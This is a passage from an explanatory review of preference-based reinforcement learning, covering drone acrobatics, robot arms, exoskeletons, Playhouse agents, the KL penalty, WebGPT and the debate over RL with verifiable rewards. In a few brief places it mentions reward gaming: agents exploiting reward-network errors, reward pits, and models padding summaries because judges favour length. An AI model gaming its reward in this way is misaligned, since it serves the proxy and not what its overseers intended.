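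No experiment comes close to meeting the second condition. If each of the Hopper's three motors could only push forwards or backwards, a clip of 60 steps would allow 2¹⁸⁰ sequences of commands, or more than 10⁵⁴. The theorem still shows what goes wrong when clips are missing. If no clip contains a backflip, the judge can't rank one, and the network's score for it is a guess based on other movements.

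According to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), later theory on learning from fixed recordings requires them to cover only what a single good policy does, rather than what every policy might do. This is much more realistic, but the recordings still have to include the good behaviour. One of the bounds in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows why. As the number of recordings N grows, the average squared error of a learned model of how the environment responds to actions shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. The average is over the situations in the recordings, so the bound does not limit the model's error in situations outside them.

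The method in that paper handles this uncertainty pessimistically, rating a policy by a cautious estimate of its value. This discourages the agent from doing anything the recordings don't support, which is sensible when mistakes have serious consequences, but it also makes the agent unlikely to discover a behaviour that the recordings lack.

An agent that keeps acting during training can widen the range of behaviour that the judge sees. Suppose a random Hopper produced something like a backflip in one clip out of 10,000. About 225 of the 900 comparisons in 2017 came from the random policy, so the judge saw about 450 random clips, and the chance that any of them contained a flip was only 4%. The judge could still favour partial successes, and each round of training would make them more common. The method depends on intermediate steps that the agent can reach by chance and the judge can recognise.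 An agent that starts from random play finds very few such steps in Montezuma's Revenge, which is probably why comparisons alone taught it nothing there.

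## Trials on physical robots

An agent that learns by trial and error fails often. In a simulator, failure does no damage, and the program can reset the robot instantly. A physical robot may break when it fails, and somebody has to pick it up and reset the task by hand. Most researchers who teach robots through comparisons therefore train the policy in simulation and load it onto the robot only after training ends.

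Running the finished policy on a robot tests whether it works outside the simulator. Every simulator simplifies things like air flow, friction and motor delays. Training favours any behaviour that raises the reward, so a policy may come to depend on those simplifications, and this dependence can't be detected from its score in simulation.

### A drone that flies loops

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) taught a small four-rotor drone the powerloop, a manoeuvre in which it flies vertical circles and is upside down at the top of each one. One person compared pairs of 1.25-second clips from the simulator and gave 1,000 usable answers. The same person answered "can't tell" for another 64 pairs, which the program replaced. Training and judging together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The judge then picked which saved version of the policy to fly.

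The policy practised in simulation for 30 million steps, or about 167 hours of flying at the real drone's rate of 50 commands per second. The judge saw about 44 minutes of footage. The policy then flew the real 220-gram drone in continuous loops without further training.

### Uncertainty in the learned reward

The 2017 system averaged three reward networks and used their disagreement only to choose which pairs to show. Merk and colleagues use five networks, and their disagreement also affects how the networks learn and what the drone tries.

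For each step of a clip, the program calculates the mean of the five outputs and their standard deviation, which measures how far apart they are. Let M(A) be the sum of the means over clip A, and let S(A) be the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. The predicted probability that the judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = Φ( (M(A) − M(B)) / √(S(A)² + S(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the area under a bell curve up to a certain point. This formula replaces the Bradley-Terry model.

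Suppose M is 3 for clip A and 2 for clip B. If the networks nearly agree, with S at 0.3 and 0.4, the denominator is 0.5 and the prediction is Φ(2), or 0.977. If S is four times as large for both clips, the denominator is 2 and the prediction is Φ(0.5), or 0.691. The Bradley-Terry model gives 0.731 in both cases. If the judge then prefers B, the loss is 3.78 in the first case and 1.18 in the second, so a surprising answer changes the networks much less when they already disagreed.

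The formula assumes that the networks' disagreements at different steps are independent. This is doubtful, because networks that disagree about one moment of a loop will probably disagree in the same way about the next. At 50 steps per second, a clip contains about 62 steps. If the disagreement were the same at every step, the true spread of the total would be about eight times what the formula gives.

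The program also uses the networks' disagreement to encourage exploration. At each step, it adds a random positive amount to the drone's reward, which tends to be larger where the networks' predictions are further apart. The drone therefore tries manoeuvres whose value the comparisons haven't settled, and the program can show clips of them to the judge. To keep the networks' predictions from becoming too similar, the program tests each network on the newest answers before retraining and restarts the worst from random weights. An additional penalty keeps the average spread of the predictions near a chosen value.

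### The 88.4% score

According to Merk and colleagues, the full method achieves 88.4% of the performance of an agent trained on a hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for the standard method. In these experiments, a simulated judge rather than a person made 1,000 comparisons by consulting the hand-written reward, and the researchers scored the drone on that same reward. The table shows each version's best average score during training, over three runs.

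| What the drone learned from | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Written reward | 432.4 | 190.8 |
| Comparisons, standard method | 238.9 | 157.5 |
| … with the new probability formula | 281.0 | 187.4 |
| … and the exploration bonus | 153.9 | 174.2 |
| … and restarts (full method) | 382.4 | 80.8 |

With three runs and so much variation, most of these differences could be luck. The full method beat the standard one by 143.5 points, with a standard error of about 102. Merk and colleagues credit the formula and the bonus with the largest gains. That fits their results on a simulated two-legged walker, but on the drone the bonus cut the score by almost half and the restarts more than doubled it.

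The 88.4% figure, like other results with simulated judges, shows only that the method can roughly recover a known formula. Merk and colleagues report no score for the policy that the person trained.

### Why the judge disagreed with the written reward

The comparison between the person and the written reward is more interesting, because the judge had written that reward. In simplified form, it is

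reward = 0.5 × speed around the circle − 3 × distance from the circle's plane − penalties for jerky commands

The judge called 76 of the 1,000 pairs a tie. In the other 924, the judge preferred the clip with the higher hand-written reward 561 times, or 60.7%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Merk and colleagues conclude that the reward misses qualities such as smoothness, timing and visual impression. They argue that inexperience can't explain the disagreement, since nobody knew the task better than this judge.

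But the choice of pairs probably lowered the agreement. The program picked many of them because the reward networks disagreed about which clip was better, and such pairs are often close. This share is a third in the description of the method but half in the list of settings. Suppose the judge and the written reward agreed on only half of these pairs. They would then have agreed on about 66% of the remaining pairs if the share was a third, or about 71% if it was half, to give 60.7% overall. Neither figure is high, but both would make the written reward look better than the overall figure does.

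Some of the disagreement may also come from the judge missing things that the formula measured correctly. The formula penalises drifting one metre out of the plane as much as flying 6 metres per second slower, but a judge watching the loop from the side would hardly notice a drift towards or away from the camera. Merk and colleagues acknowledge that judgments depend on the viewpoint, and that a judge can't see how much energy the drone uses or how fast it is commanded to turn.

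The judge also chose the first clip in 519 of the 924 comparisons (56%), which is more than chance would easily explain. The order in which the program arranged the clips may be responsible, or the judge may have slightly favoured one side. Merk and colleagues don't report showing any pair twice, so it isn't clear how often the judge would have given the same answer again.

The drone also learned to fly loops from the hand-written reward. A formula can rank many pairs of mediocre clips differently from a judge and still give the right manoeuvre the highest score. The 60.7% agreement between the judge's choices and the formula's scores is good evidence that the two relied on different criteria or different information, but it doesn't show that the formula was inadequate for teaching the loop.

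### The figure-eight

Merk and colleagues then taught the drone a vertical figure-eight from human comparisons alone, without changing the method's settings. The real drone flew it. Their evidence is an image of the flight, and they don't score the result or report how many comparisons the training took.

The figure-eight is new in that nobody had rewarded it or demonstrated it to the drone. The drone probably didn't fly it at the start either, because agents in these experiments often got no further than half a flip. The trainer did have it in mind, though, and a programmer might specify it by adapting the written reward for the loop to use two circles instead of one, with a rule for when to switch between them. Merk and colleagues don't report trying this.

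The paper uses the figure-eight to illustrate how "non-expert users" can specify new skills. However, the person who judged the figure-eight was an expert who had written the reward for it, and the paper reports no trial with a non-expert.

### What hardware adds as evidence

The researchers flew four policies on the real drone. One had learned from the written reward, two from simulated comparisons and one from the person's comparisons. All four flew continuous loops, including the one trained with the standard method, whose average score in simulation was little more than half that of the written reward. The flights show that the simulator was accurate enough and that the policies did not depend on its errors, but not that comparisons taught the loop better than the written reward did, or that human comparisons were better than simulated ones.

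Cao and colleagues give more precise results for their method, which combines a rough reward with a learned correction. They trained policies for a robot arm in simulation and ran each on a physical Franka arm, with 100 real trials per result. After 800,000 steps of simulated practice, their arm picked up a cube and reached the target in 95% of trials, while PEBBLE's never did. On a pushing task, their method succeeded in 95% of trials and PEBBLE in 90%. These are good measurements of whether a policy transfers to a robot. However, the comparisons came from a program that read the true reward, not from a person. The program made 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps, so it would have made 8,000 by step 800,000.

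The researchers also had to attach a printed marker to the cube so that they could use a camera to find its position, which the simulator had supplied directly.

Much of the training stays in simulation partly because it requires so much practice. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) trains a new walking policy for a four-legged robot from scratch after every ten comparisons. Each policy practises for about 4.9 million steps, which would take a real robot more than 27 hours at 50 steps per second. The method starts from scratch because a policy that only builds on the previous one tends to produce similar clips, and a judge may be unable to say which is better.

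Their program compares clips from different policies. A separate network learns from past pairs that the judge couldn't separate, and predicts which new pairs a judge will be able to answer. The program favours those pairs, and it also rewards each new policy for being easy to compare with the earlier ones:

reward = 0.4 × learned reward + 0.6 × predicted ease of comparison

This is almost the opposite of the drone study's approach. When the reward networks disagree about a pair, the judge's answer is very informative, but only if the judge can give one.

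Kadokawa and colleagues report that DAPPER needed fewer comparisons than earlier methods and was the only one that learned consistently as the pairs became harder to judge. They also ran the learned policies on a real robot. They believe theirs is the first use of learning from comparisons for four-legged walking, although PEBBLE had applied it to a simulated four-legged robot in 2021. DAPPER is meant for human judges, but Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, describe it as using a model that interprets images to evaluate behaviour automatically. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how well people can judge a robot's walk.

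### Robot arms that practise in the real world

A robot gets far less practice outside a simulator, so it usually starts with knowledge learned elsewhere. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna, 2022) trained reward models on data from earlier tasks and adapted them to a new task with a handful of comparisons. This reduced the feedback needed for a set of simulated arm tasks by a factor of 20, which made it practical to use human judges. Hejna also demonstrated the method on a real Franka Panda arm. The reduction presumably depends on how closely the new task resembles the earlier ones, so it may be smallest for the most unusual behaviours.

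Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, started from a policy network that had already learned general robot control from other data. For three of their four tasks, they also began with 100 to 148 recorded demonstrations. They then collected 128 to 400 practice runs per task on a real arm for comparison.

Torne and colleagues' main change was to let judges compare two runs separately on qualities such as speed, smoothness and hygiene. A judge may not know which run is better overall if one arm scoops up a piece of toast with a spatula and drops it, while another picks the toast up unhygienically with its gripper. For the toast task, judges made more than 1,400 separate judgments on 295 pairs, using 41 different labels they wrote themselves.

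A vision-language reward model scores each recorded run on a criterion written in words. The policy then learns to reproduce the actions in every run, with that run's scores included in its instructions. To get a good performance, the researchers ask for high scores. This method needs much less practice than ordinary reinforcement learning because even poor runs teach the policy which actions lead to low scores.

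The table gives success rates over 20 real trials per task.

| What the arm learned from | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Demonstrations and successful runs | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Overall comparisons, same number of pairs | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Overall comparisons, more pairs | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
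| Comparisons on separate criteria | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Asking people to compare runs on separate criteria led to twice the average success rate of the next best method. Asking simply which run was better did no better on average than imitating successful runs, even with about five times as many pairs on the toast and table tasks. For long tasks that can go wrong in several ways, how people are asked to compare runs may matter more than how many comparisons they make.

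Three co-authors carried out the real-world work, including collecting the preferences, so at least some of the judges in this study also knew the method. Torne and colleagues report that as the arm learned to fold shorts, the judges first cared whether each fold happened at all, and later about wrinkles and alignment. This fits the idea that judges discover what they want while comparing, although the paper also lists shorts folding among the tasks whose criteria were fixed in advance.

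The arm mostly got better at tasks that people had shown it or could easily have shown it. The clearest new behaviour appeared only in simulation, where the recordings contained fast and slow runs that put a nut on a left-hand peg, but only slow runs for the right-hand peg. When directed to put the nut on the right-hand peg quickly, the policy took about 253 steps, while policies trained on overall comparisons took more than 390. It combined speed with the right-hand peg, which had appeared only separately in the recordings.

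Splitting up the question also helps when the judge is a language model. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to compare runs by a simulated four-legged robot on how closely it followed commanded speeds, how stable it was and how smoothly it moved. Its answers agreed with the relevant part of an expert's reward 88% of the time for speed, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. When it was asked a single overall question, its answers agreed with the full reward only 63% of the time. With 500 pairs of runs for each reward model, the robot learned to follow commands on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles about as well as with the expert's reward, and better on some terrains. No person judged these runs, and no physical robot was used. The behaviour wasn't new either, since a standard reward for it has existed for years.

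### Choosing from a range of gaits

In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) avoided retraining by first training one policy in simulation to obey any combination of five numbers, which set the robot's speed, its forward or backward tilt, and which of three gaits it used. A user then asks for, say, a "happy" walk. GPT-4 suggests several settings, the user watches the results and ranks them, and a program finds the setting that best fits the ranking. The researchers used the policy on Pupper v3, a small four-legged robot.

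Ranking four walks gives six comparisons, one for each pair. The program then assumes that if one walk is preferred to another, any short stretch of the first is also preferred to any short stretch of the second. This provides many more training examples, but they all come from the same few opinions.

In simulated tests with five moods, the method chose settings with an average squared error of 0.223, compared with 0.455 for comparing random settings and 0.821 for GPT-4 alone. In the user study, people preferred the method's walks to those of the other methods 76% of the time.

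Clark and colleagues need so few answers because the user chooses from movements the robot can already make. A happy walk may be a new combination of settings, but the robot already knows how to walk. The comparisons only have to identify five numbers, whereas the drone had to learn to fly a loop.

### Exoskeletons that their wearers judge

A leg exoskeleton is a motorised frame that moves with or for its wearer. Only the wearer can judge its movements, because an observer can't feel whether a step is comfortable. This avoids the viewpoint problem that affected the drone study, but the wearer has to walk for every comparison.

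Researchers had previously tuned exoskeleton gaits by numbers such as the energy needed to travel a given distance. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) instead asked wearers of the Atalante exoskeleton to compare one trial of walking with another and to suggest improvements. They used comparisons rather than scores because walking in an exoskeleton is unfamiliar and hard to rate. Their system consistently found settings that the wearers preferred.

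The program can work with few trials because it assumes that similar settings feel similar. If a wearer likes a certain step length, a slightly longer one is probably tolerable too. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates how good each setting is and how uncertain that estimate is. The alternative is to train a network on the preferences of many people, which are harder to collect.

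These studies did not teach a new behaviour. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) is a clear example. Its program could tune more settings than earlier work, which had tuned at most two or relied on expert knowledge to narrow the search. But it drew every gait from a library that engineers had calculated beforehand, so the wearer was looking for the most comfortable version of a walk that the exoskeleton could already perform.

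The library is also a sensible safety measure. The person judging the gaits is strapped into the machine, and a policy that starts with random movements, like the Hopper's, might injure them. Calculating the gaits first rules out most of the dangerous ones, but the machine can then explore very little, because it cannot try any walk that the engineers' method would not produce.

Even so, exoskeleton comfort is a better example than the backflip of a goal that is hard to code. A simulator can measure how far the Hopper has turned, but no sensor directly measures comfort. The 2020 study used its wearers' choices to suggest measurements for engineers to consider when designing future gaits. If such measurements predict comfort well enough, a programmer could eventually write a reward that uses them, but finding that reward would still have required the comparisons.

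Answering took more physical effort for participants in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) than for the contractors of 2017, who could answer 12 questions about video clips in a minute. Participants walked on a treadmill at 1.1 metres per second and first spent 10 minutes getting used to the device. They then made 12 comparisons between patterns of hip assistance, and after each one they walked without assistance while telling the experimenter which pattern they preferred. The researchers had used a pilot study to choose the timing and number of comparisons, so that people would not get tired or forget the first pattern before they felt the second. After a rest, the participants made another round of comparisons to check the result.

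Regulation may limit such personal tuning. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* notes that medical leg exoskeletons in the United States need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which would be a heavy burden if every wearer had a different learned policy. Its method sorts users into a few groups with similar preferences and trains one policy for each group. In tests with 30 simulated users, each of whom labelled 50 or 100 clips as good or bad, three or five shared policies satisfied users better than a single policy for everyone or a separate one for each person. The walking and running robots were also simulated, and the paper leaves trials with people and physical robots to future work.

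## Agents that start from human data: virtual worlds and language models

When a user picked a "happy" walk for the small robot Pupper, the robot could already make every movement on offer. Similarly, a policy that has learned to imitate people may already do what the judge wants some of the time, in which case comparisons might only make it do so more often. Virtual worlds and language models are good places to test whether training adds behaviours to such a policy or selects among the ones it has.

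### Marks of progress in a virtual house

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent in the Playhouse, a simulated house full of furniture and small objects. In each five-minute session, one player (the setter) gives instructions or asks questions, and another (the solver) responds. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing these roles and trained the agent to imitate the solvers. People then played as setters with this agent, and raters watched recordings of those sessions.

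Raters marked moments when the solver made progress or a mistake, rather than comparing clips from different sessions. Two sessions can differ in the room, the instruction and the conversation, which makes it hard to judge which went better, and the same session is hard to stage twice. If the setter asked for a tissue roll in the bathtub, picking up the roll would earn a positive mark and dropping it on the floor a negative one. Raters made 5,104,000 marks across 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. The episodes total about 30,000 hours of recordings, although raters could skim them.

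The researchers treat each mark as a comparison between two moments of the same episode. Their reward network gives a score, U, to everything that has happened up to a given moment. If there is a positive mark between two moments, they assume the rater prefers the later one, and if there is a negative mark, the earlier one. They fit the network to these preferences with the Bradley-Terry model. They skip pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them, and train the network to give the two moments similar scores if there are no marks between them. They also created artificial mistakes, for example by matching a recording with an instruction from a different recording.

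The agent's reward at each step is the change in U. Suppose U is 0 at the start, 1.5 after the agent picks up the roll, 0.5 after it drops the roll, and 3 when the roll is in the bathtub. The rewards are +1.5, −1 and +2.5, which add up to the final score of 3. If dropping the roll always lowered U by as much as picking it up had raised it, the agent would gain nothing by doing both repeatedly. This should prevent the simplest kind of reward pit, in which an Atari agent could collect the same reward forever.

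Practising with live people would have taken too long, so the program recreated the starting layout of a recorded session and replayed the setter's part while the agent acted freely. A replayed setter can't answer questions, which made it hard for the agent to learn real conversation. The agent also trained on the human recordings throughout.

### Better than imitation

On instructions to put one object next to another, imitation stopped improving the agent after about 700,000 updates. Reinforcement learning on the learned reward then roughly doubled its success rate. The researchers also collected 162 situations from sessions in which setters had tried to challenge the agent, and had people judge ten attempts at each. The agent trained with reinforcement learning did significantly better than the imitation agent, and better than a version of it with more than twice as many parameters.

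In live sessions, people judged 89% of the agent's interactions successful. The paper gives this as 93% of the human success rate in some places and 92% in others, so people succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time. The agent also finished tasks faster than the imitation agent.

Abramson and colleagues trained other agents on hand-written rewards for six kinds of task, such as lifting, counting and naming colours. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on the 162 situations taken from sessions with people. This is good evidence that six scripted rewards are a poor substitute for human judgement of open-ended requests. It is weaker evidence against hand-written rewards in general, because the scripted tasks also used artificial language and covered far fewer requests. The agents may have failed because they practised too narrow a set of instructions, even if the program scored their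 attempts correctly.

The researchers then repeated the process for one task, building a tower. They collected 55,000 episodes in which setters asked the imitation agent for towers of particular objects or in particular places. Raters marked these episodes, and the researchers trained a new agent on the resulting reward. That agent took part in another 66,000 episodes, which the researchers used to update the reward network and train a second agent. Each round improved the agent, and the second agent scored higher than people did.

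This looks more like better execution than a new behaviour. People could build the towers, since the researchers compared the agent's performance with theirs, and the setters explicitly asked for towers. Abramson and colleagues don't report how often the imitation agent succeeded before the first round, or whether the final agent used a building method missing from the recordings. Stacking objects in a way no player had tried would be better evidence of something new than a higher success rate. The doubled success rate on placing objects has the same limitation, because the agent must already have succeeded sometimes for its rate to double.

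The marks may even discourage unfamiliar methods. Abramson and colleagues warn that an agent may avoid an action that raters have often marked as a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. A rater who sees the agent carry a chair away from the tower may mark this as irrelevant, although the agent needs the space. Abramson and colleagues also say that reward networks like theirs are reliable only near the current policy's behaviour, so they collected new marks after each round.

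### How the KL penalty limits change

A formula describes the best that training can do with a language model's starting policy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started with GPT-2, a model that had learned to predict text from the internet. People chose the best of four continuations of a passage, a network learned to predict their choices, and the model trained on

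penalised reward = r(y) − β ln(π(y) / ρ(y))

Here r(y) is the learned reward for a text y, ρ(y) is the probability that the starting model writes it, π(y) is the probability that the trained model does, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty reduces the reward for texts that the trained model is more likely to write than the starting model. The average penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' outputs differ.

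The policy with the highest average penalised reward is

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the penalised reward. For any policy π, the average becomes β ln Z − β KL(π, π*). The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so no other policy does as well.

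Suppose the starting model produces some behaviour once in a million attempts, and this behaviour earns 5 points more reward than everything else. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies its odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, which raises its probability to about 2%. At β = 0.25, the factor is exp(20), or about 485 million, which raises it to 99.8%. But a behaviour that starts with zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward.

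The penalty therefore allows rare behaviours to become dominant. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to keep the divergence at a chosen level, which was 10 for one of their tasks. A divergence of 10 is enough to raise the probability of a behaviour from one in a million to about 76%.

Language models of this kind give every text some probability. Even a program that picked tokens (words or parts of words) at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 would write any particular 24-token continuation about once in 10¹¹³ attempts. The phrase "present in the starting model" is therefore meaningful only with a limit on the number of attempts, and the disagreement over what training adds is partly about that limit.

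Training may also miss the optimum because it can reinforce only what the model writes during training. Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million samples. If a behaviour started at one in a million samples and stayed at that rate, it would appear about twice, with a 14% chance of not appearing at all. The judges made 5,000 choices among four continuations, so they saw only 20,000 texts, and the chance that any of these included the behaviour is about 2%. If none did, the network estimates the behaviour's reward without having had an example, as with a backflip that no clip contains. In a test with an automatic reward, the trained model was still well short of the calculated optimum after 2 million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap.

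### From occasional copying to constant copying

Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons to teach GPT-2 to continue stories in a happier or more descriptive style. Judges preferred the trained model's continuations to the starting model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. They also preferred the happy continuations 77% of the time to those of a model trained on scores from a program that had learned to recognise positive product reviews. GPT-2 could already write a cheerful sentence, so these figures don't clearly show that it gained a new ability.

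The summaries show selection more directly. The starting model sometimes copied from the article, and it was accurate when it did. Judges were instructed to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. After 60,000 comparisons, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time when summarising news articles. It began 77.6% of news summaries with the article's first three words, up from 10.4%. The authors checked 30 news summaries and found 29 accurate, compared with 6 from the starting model.

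The researchers repeated the training with a model that had first learned to imitate human-written summaries, which rarely copy. It copied only 6% of its sentences from Reddit posts and 30% from news articles. Both versions trained on people's choices about the same task, but they behaved very differently because they started from different policies.

### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

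In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used larger models and supervised their judges more closely. They first trained models to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. Judges preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained using these comparisons to the users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only by imitation.

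Judges preferred the summaries of a larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model about 70% of the time. OpenAI reports that judges tended to favour longer summaries, so the models learned to write up to the length limit. After adjusting for length, the rate falls to 65%. OpenAI also cautions that the models had probably not reached human-level performance, because the Reddit summaries were not the best that people could write.

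Picking the best of an imitation model's summaries can be enough to beat human writers. A model trained on thousands of people's summaries learns to write both good and bad ones. Suppose its summaries have the same distribution of quality as the human ones. If a perfect judge picks the best of n attempts, the chosen summary beats a randomly chosen human one with probability n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 summaries is equally likely to be the best. With two attempts, the model wins 67% of the time.

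The judges' scores also fit this explanation. Judges gave a perfect 7 out of 7 to 20% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model, 23% of the human summaries, and 45% of the summaries from the model of the same size trained on comparisons. The imitation model could already write top-rated summaries, and training on comparisons more than doubled how often it did. Stiennon and colleagues didn't test whether spending the same money on high-quality human summaries to imitate would have produced a similar improvement.

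### Picking the best of 64 answers

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared reinforcement learning with a method that only selects among a model's answers. They gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser, with commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote, to answer questions from a Reddit forum. GPT-3 couldn't use these commands at first, so they trained it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. People then made about 21,500 comparisons between answers, most of which the researchers used to train a reward network.

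The researchers used this network in two ways. They trained the imitation model on the learned reward with a KL penalty. They also tried a method called best-of-64, in which the unchanged imitation model wrote 64 answers to each question and the network picked the one with the highest score. Best-of-64 can increase the probability of any answer by at most a factor of 64, so a one-in-a-million answer remains very rare.

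People preferred best-of-64 answers to single answers from the imitation model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods was hardly better than using best-of-64 alone. People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the forum's most popular answers 69% of the time.

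In this study, selection therefore produced all of the improvement that comparisons brought, and it improved answers more than reinforcement learning did. The one clearly new skill, operating the browser, came from the demonstrations. Nakano and colleagues point out, however, that best-of-64 used far more computing per answer and could visit many more websites before choosing an answer. They add that the reward network had trained mostly on answers from the imitation model and from best-of-n selection, so reinforcement learning may have exploited the network's errors more easily. A better-run training process might still have found answers that 64 attempts would miss.

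### The case for selection, from automatically checked answers

The studies so far used human judgments, but the main dispute about selection in language models concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program instead of a person checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

A program can check thousands of attempts, so researchers can measure what the starting model is able to do. Their usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

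1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a starting model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average success rate is 5.5% with one attempt per problem and 96% with 256. Suppose training then raises the first probability to 90% and reduces the second to zero. The average rises to 45% with one attempt, but it can never exceed 50%, however many attempts the model gets. The trained model is much more reliable overall, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

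Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better than their starting models with a few attempts but worse with tens or hundreds, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one set of mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the set than the trained version did in 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved in 256 attempts.

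Some of the starting models' late successes might have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard questions. In one set of school mathematics problems, the starting model had answered 25 such questions correctly, and its reasoning was correct at least once on 24 of them. The trained model's reasoning met the same standard on 23 of 25. The starting model also already gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems.

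A model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its starting model, however many attempts each was given. As in WebGPT, training on demonstrations improved the model in a way that reward-based training had not.

Later results mostly agree for small and medium numbers of attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a very cheap test on a 14-billion-parameter model. Training raised the success rate by 2.1 points with one attempt and about 4.8 points with 4 to 16, but the starting model was ahead with 64. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates new knowledge from other improvements, such as finishing an answer within the length limit. It counts a success as new knowledge only if the starting model completed eight attempts and got them all wrong. This standard is generous, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts 66%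 of the time. Even so, training "rarely" extends a model's reach, according to the paper's subtitle.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) studied the behaviour, rather than the scores, of agents that work through a computer's command line. A language model checked each run for 60 low-level skills. Skills that were rare before reinforcement learning tended to stay rare, and skills that had appeared together still did, with a correlation of 0.83. The paper concludes that training mainly changes how agents select and combine existing skills. However, the researchers wrote the list of 60 skills in advance, so a skill they had not thought of could not have appeared in the results.

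### The case for acquisition

ProRL (2025), the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues, also used automatically checked answers. It argues that long enough reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the starting model fails even with extensive sampling. Such claims are hard to settle with ordinary language models because nobody knows everything in their training data.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small model from scratch on an artificial puzzle. The puzzle's rules replace strings of letters with single letters. For example, *ae* becomes *c*, and *bc* becomes *a*. The model first learned from chains of single steps. It then had to reduce a long string to one target letter. It received a reward of 1 if it wrote its steps in the right format and ended on the target,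 and 0 otherwise. It could write at most 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems in single steps.

The table gives the number of problems that the starting model solved at each level of difficulty, out of 16.

| Attempts per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

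After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve problems from the hardest levels within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that combine several steps, such as replacing *bae* directly with *a*, although its first training data contained only single steps. These shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook single steps by about 12,500. The model also reused the same shortcuts on later problems.

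The researchers compared this with a method that keeps the model's successful attempts and trains it to imitate them. Imitation improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, because successful attempts can contain invalid steps that happened to do no harm, and the model learned to copy those too. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. If an invalid step appears in two of four successful attempts and three of four failed ones, imitation still trains the model to reproduce it, while reinforcement learning discourages it because it occurs more often in failures.

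This is the best evidence here that reward-based training can build a behaviour that the starting model almost never produces. It doesn't show that the behaviour was absent, since a model with a small success rate could still fail 1,024 times in a row. The length limit also explains why the starting model failed on the hardest problems, since it might have solved some of them by single steps with more room to write. The shortcuts are the new behaviour, whether or not the starting model could already have solved the problems.

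Abdulsalam and colleagues saw a similar result when Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, learned to simplify logical circuits. After training, it found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. It also applied its shortcuts to a type of problem that had never required them in training.

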